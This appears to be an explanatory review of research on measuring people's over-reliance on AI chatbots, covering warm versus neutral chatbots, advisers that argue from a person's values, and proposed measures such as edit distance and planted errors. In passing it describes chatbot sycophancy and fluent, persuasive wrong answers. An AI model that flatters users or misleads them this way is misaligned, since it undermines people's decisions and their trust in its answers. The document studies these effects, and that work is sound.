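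Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same facts as the neutral version but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but people who had the warm chatbot were more likely to choose its answer when it was wrong. The estimated odds roughly doubled, so someone with a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 47% chance with the warm one.

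The estimated effect was almost the same size for right and wrong answers (0.66 and 0.72 on the model's scale). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it only just missed significance for right ones. The data fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people agree with a chatbot more whether it is right or wrong. If so, warmth would help people when the chatbot is right and harm them when it is wrong, as a rise in trust would. The warm chatbot had no detectable effect on accuracy.

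The sample is also unusual because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install a browser extension. Those who stayed may be more comfortable with technology than most chatbot users.

### Choosing an adviser when no answer is correct

People also ask chatbots questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to take a promotion that would leave less time for their children. The checking rule doesn't apply to them, since there are no errors to catch. Park and colleagues instead tested what people want from an adviser. Their participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then gave each participant three AI advisers:

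- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values.
- One recommended the same option for other reasons.
- One used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who cares most about family to take the promotion, because the money would help support them.

People chose the last adviser most often, in 40% of cases, about 8 percentage points more than the first and 10 more than the second. Some may have wanted to hear a case against their own inclination from someone who shared their priorities. The preference is fairly mild, since random choice would give each adviser 33%. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation.

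The preference weakened when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks, shifting by 13 points towards the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons. People may be happy to hear a different view but not want an AI to act on one. A researcher who counted only how often people agreed with an adviser's recommendation would miss the value they saw in its reasons.

Researchers can ask how sure people are of a choice even when it has no correct answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of chatbots' tendency to agree with users, does this with tasks such as the dictator game, in which a person decides how much money to give someone else. After talking to a chatbot, participants make their choice and rate how certain they are that the best amount for them, given their own preferences, is within 10 cents of what they chose. They also estimate what share of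 other participants chose more than a certain amount, and can earn 25 cents if they are within 5 percentage points. Comparing people who had different conversations can show whether a chatbot made them surer of their choice, but not whether the choice was good.

### Proposed measurements for language models

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measurements fail for language models, because there is often no single moment when a person accepts or rejects advice. Ana might ask a chatbot for a letter to a supplier, object to its tone, keep two paragraphs and rewrite the third. They propose other measurements:

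| Problem | Proposed measurement |
|---|---|
| Influence builds up over a conversation | Track how much the person adopts after each message |
| People use only part of an answer | Compare the AI's text with the final text, by sentence and by paragraph |
| Success means different things for different tasks | Record whether people reached their goal, sometimes days or weeks later |
| No answer is correct | Follow people's goals, well-being and later behaviour |
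| Wrong answers are fluent and persuasive | Plant errors, then compare how often people follow the AI with how often it is right, and record whether they check |

*Edit distance* is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the text. If Ana changes 20 words in a 200-word letter, the result is about 0.1. She would get the same score whether she read every sentence carefully and found little to change or barely looked at the letter. The score shows how much text she kept, but a researcher would need other evidence to judge whether she kept too much.

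Planting errors and comparing reliance with accuracy comes closer to testing whether reliance is warranted, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot is right on 60% of history questions and 95% of geography questions, and people follow it 90% of the time on both. This doesn't necessarily mean they ignore its accuracy, because someone who would get only 40% of the history questions right alone, and can't tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, should follow it every time on both subjects. So researchers need a separate benchmark for each kind of question that takes into account how well people do alone.

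Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not getting the result you wanted. This helps with tasks with no answer key, but like a simple count of accepted wrong answers, it treats bad luck as over-reliance. Under-reliance is harder to identify, because it requires knowing that relying on the model would have worked.

### Evidence from real use

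Most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence from practice and that the known cases of harm are often isolated. They attribute this partly to a lack of good measurements and reasonably argue that it doesn't show over-reliance is rare, but it doesn't show that over-reliance is common either. In the incident reports they examined, over-reliance made up a fairly steady share of all incidents between 2015 and 2025, so the rise in such cases may mostly reflect growth in AI use and reporting.

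Experiments that resemble ordinary searching give mixed results. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people choosing between several options visited fewer websites with ChatGPT than with Google, but did equally well. They also describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions with an AI's help checked less than people without it and did worse. Recording only how often people checked would not have shown that less checking came with worse results in just one of the studies.

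The right amount of checking will also change as chatbots improve. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a chatbot's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, the most a perfect check can be worth falls from $5 to $1. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be harder to spot, and if a check catches only half of them, it is worth at most 50 cents. People who check less over time may therefore be responding sensibly. But they may also start trusting chatbots with bigger decisions. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, a perfect check on the 99% accurate chatbot is worth up to $10, twice as much as a check on the 95% accurate chatbot when a wrong answer cost $100.
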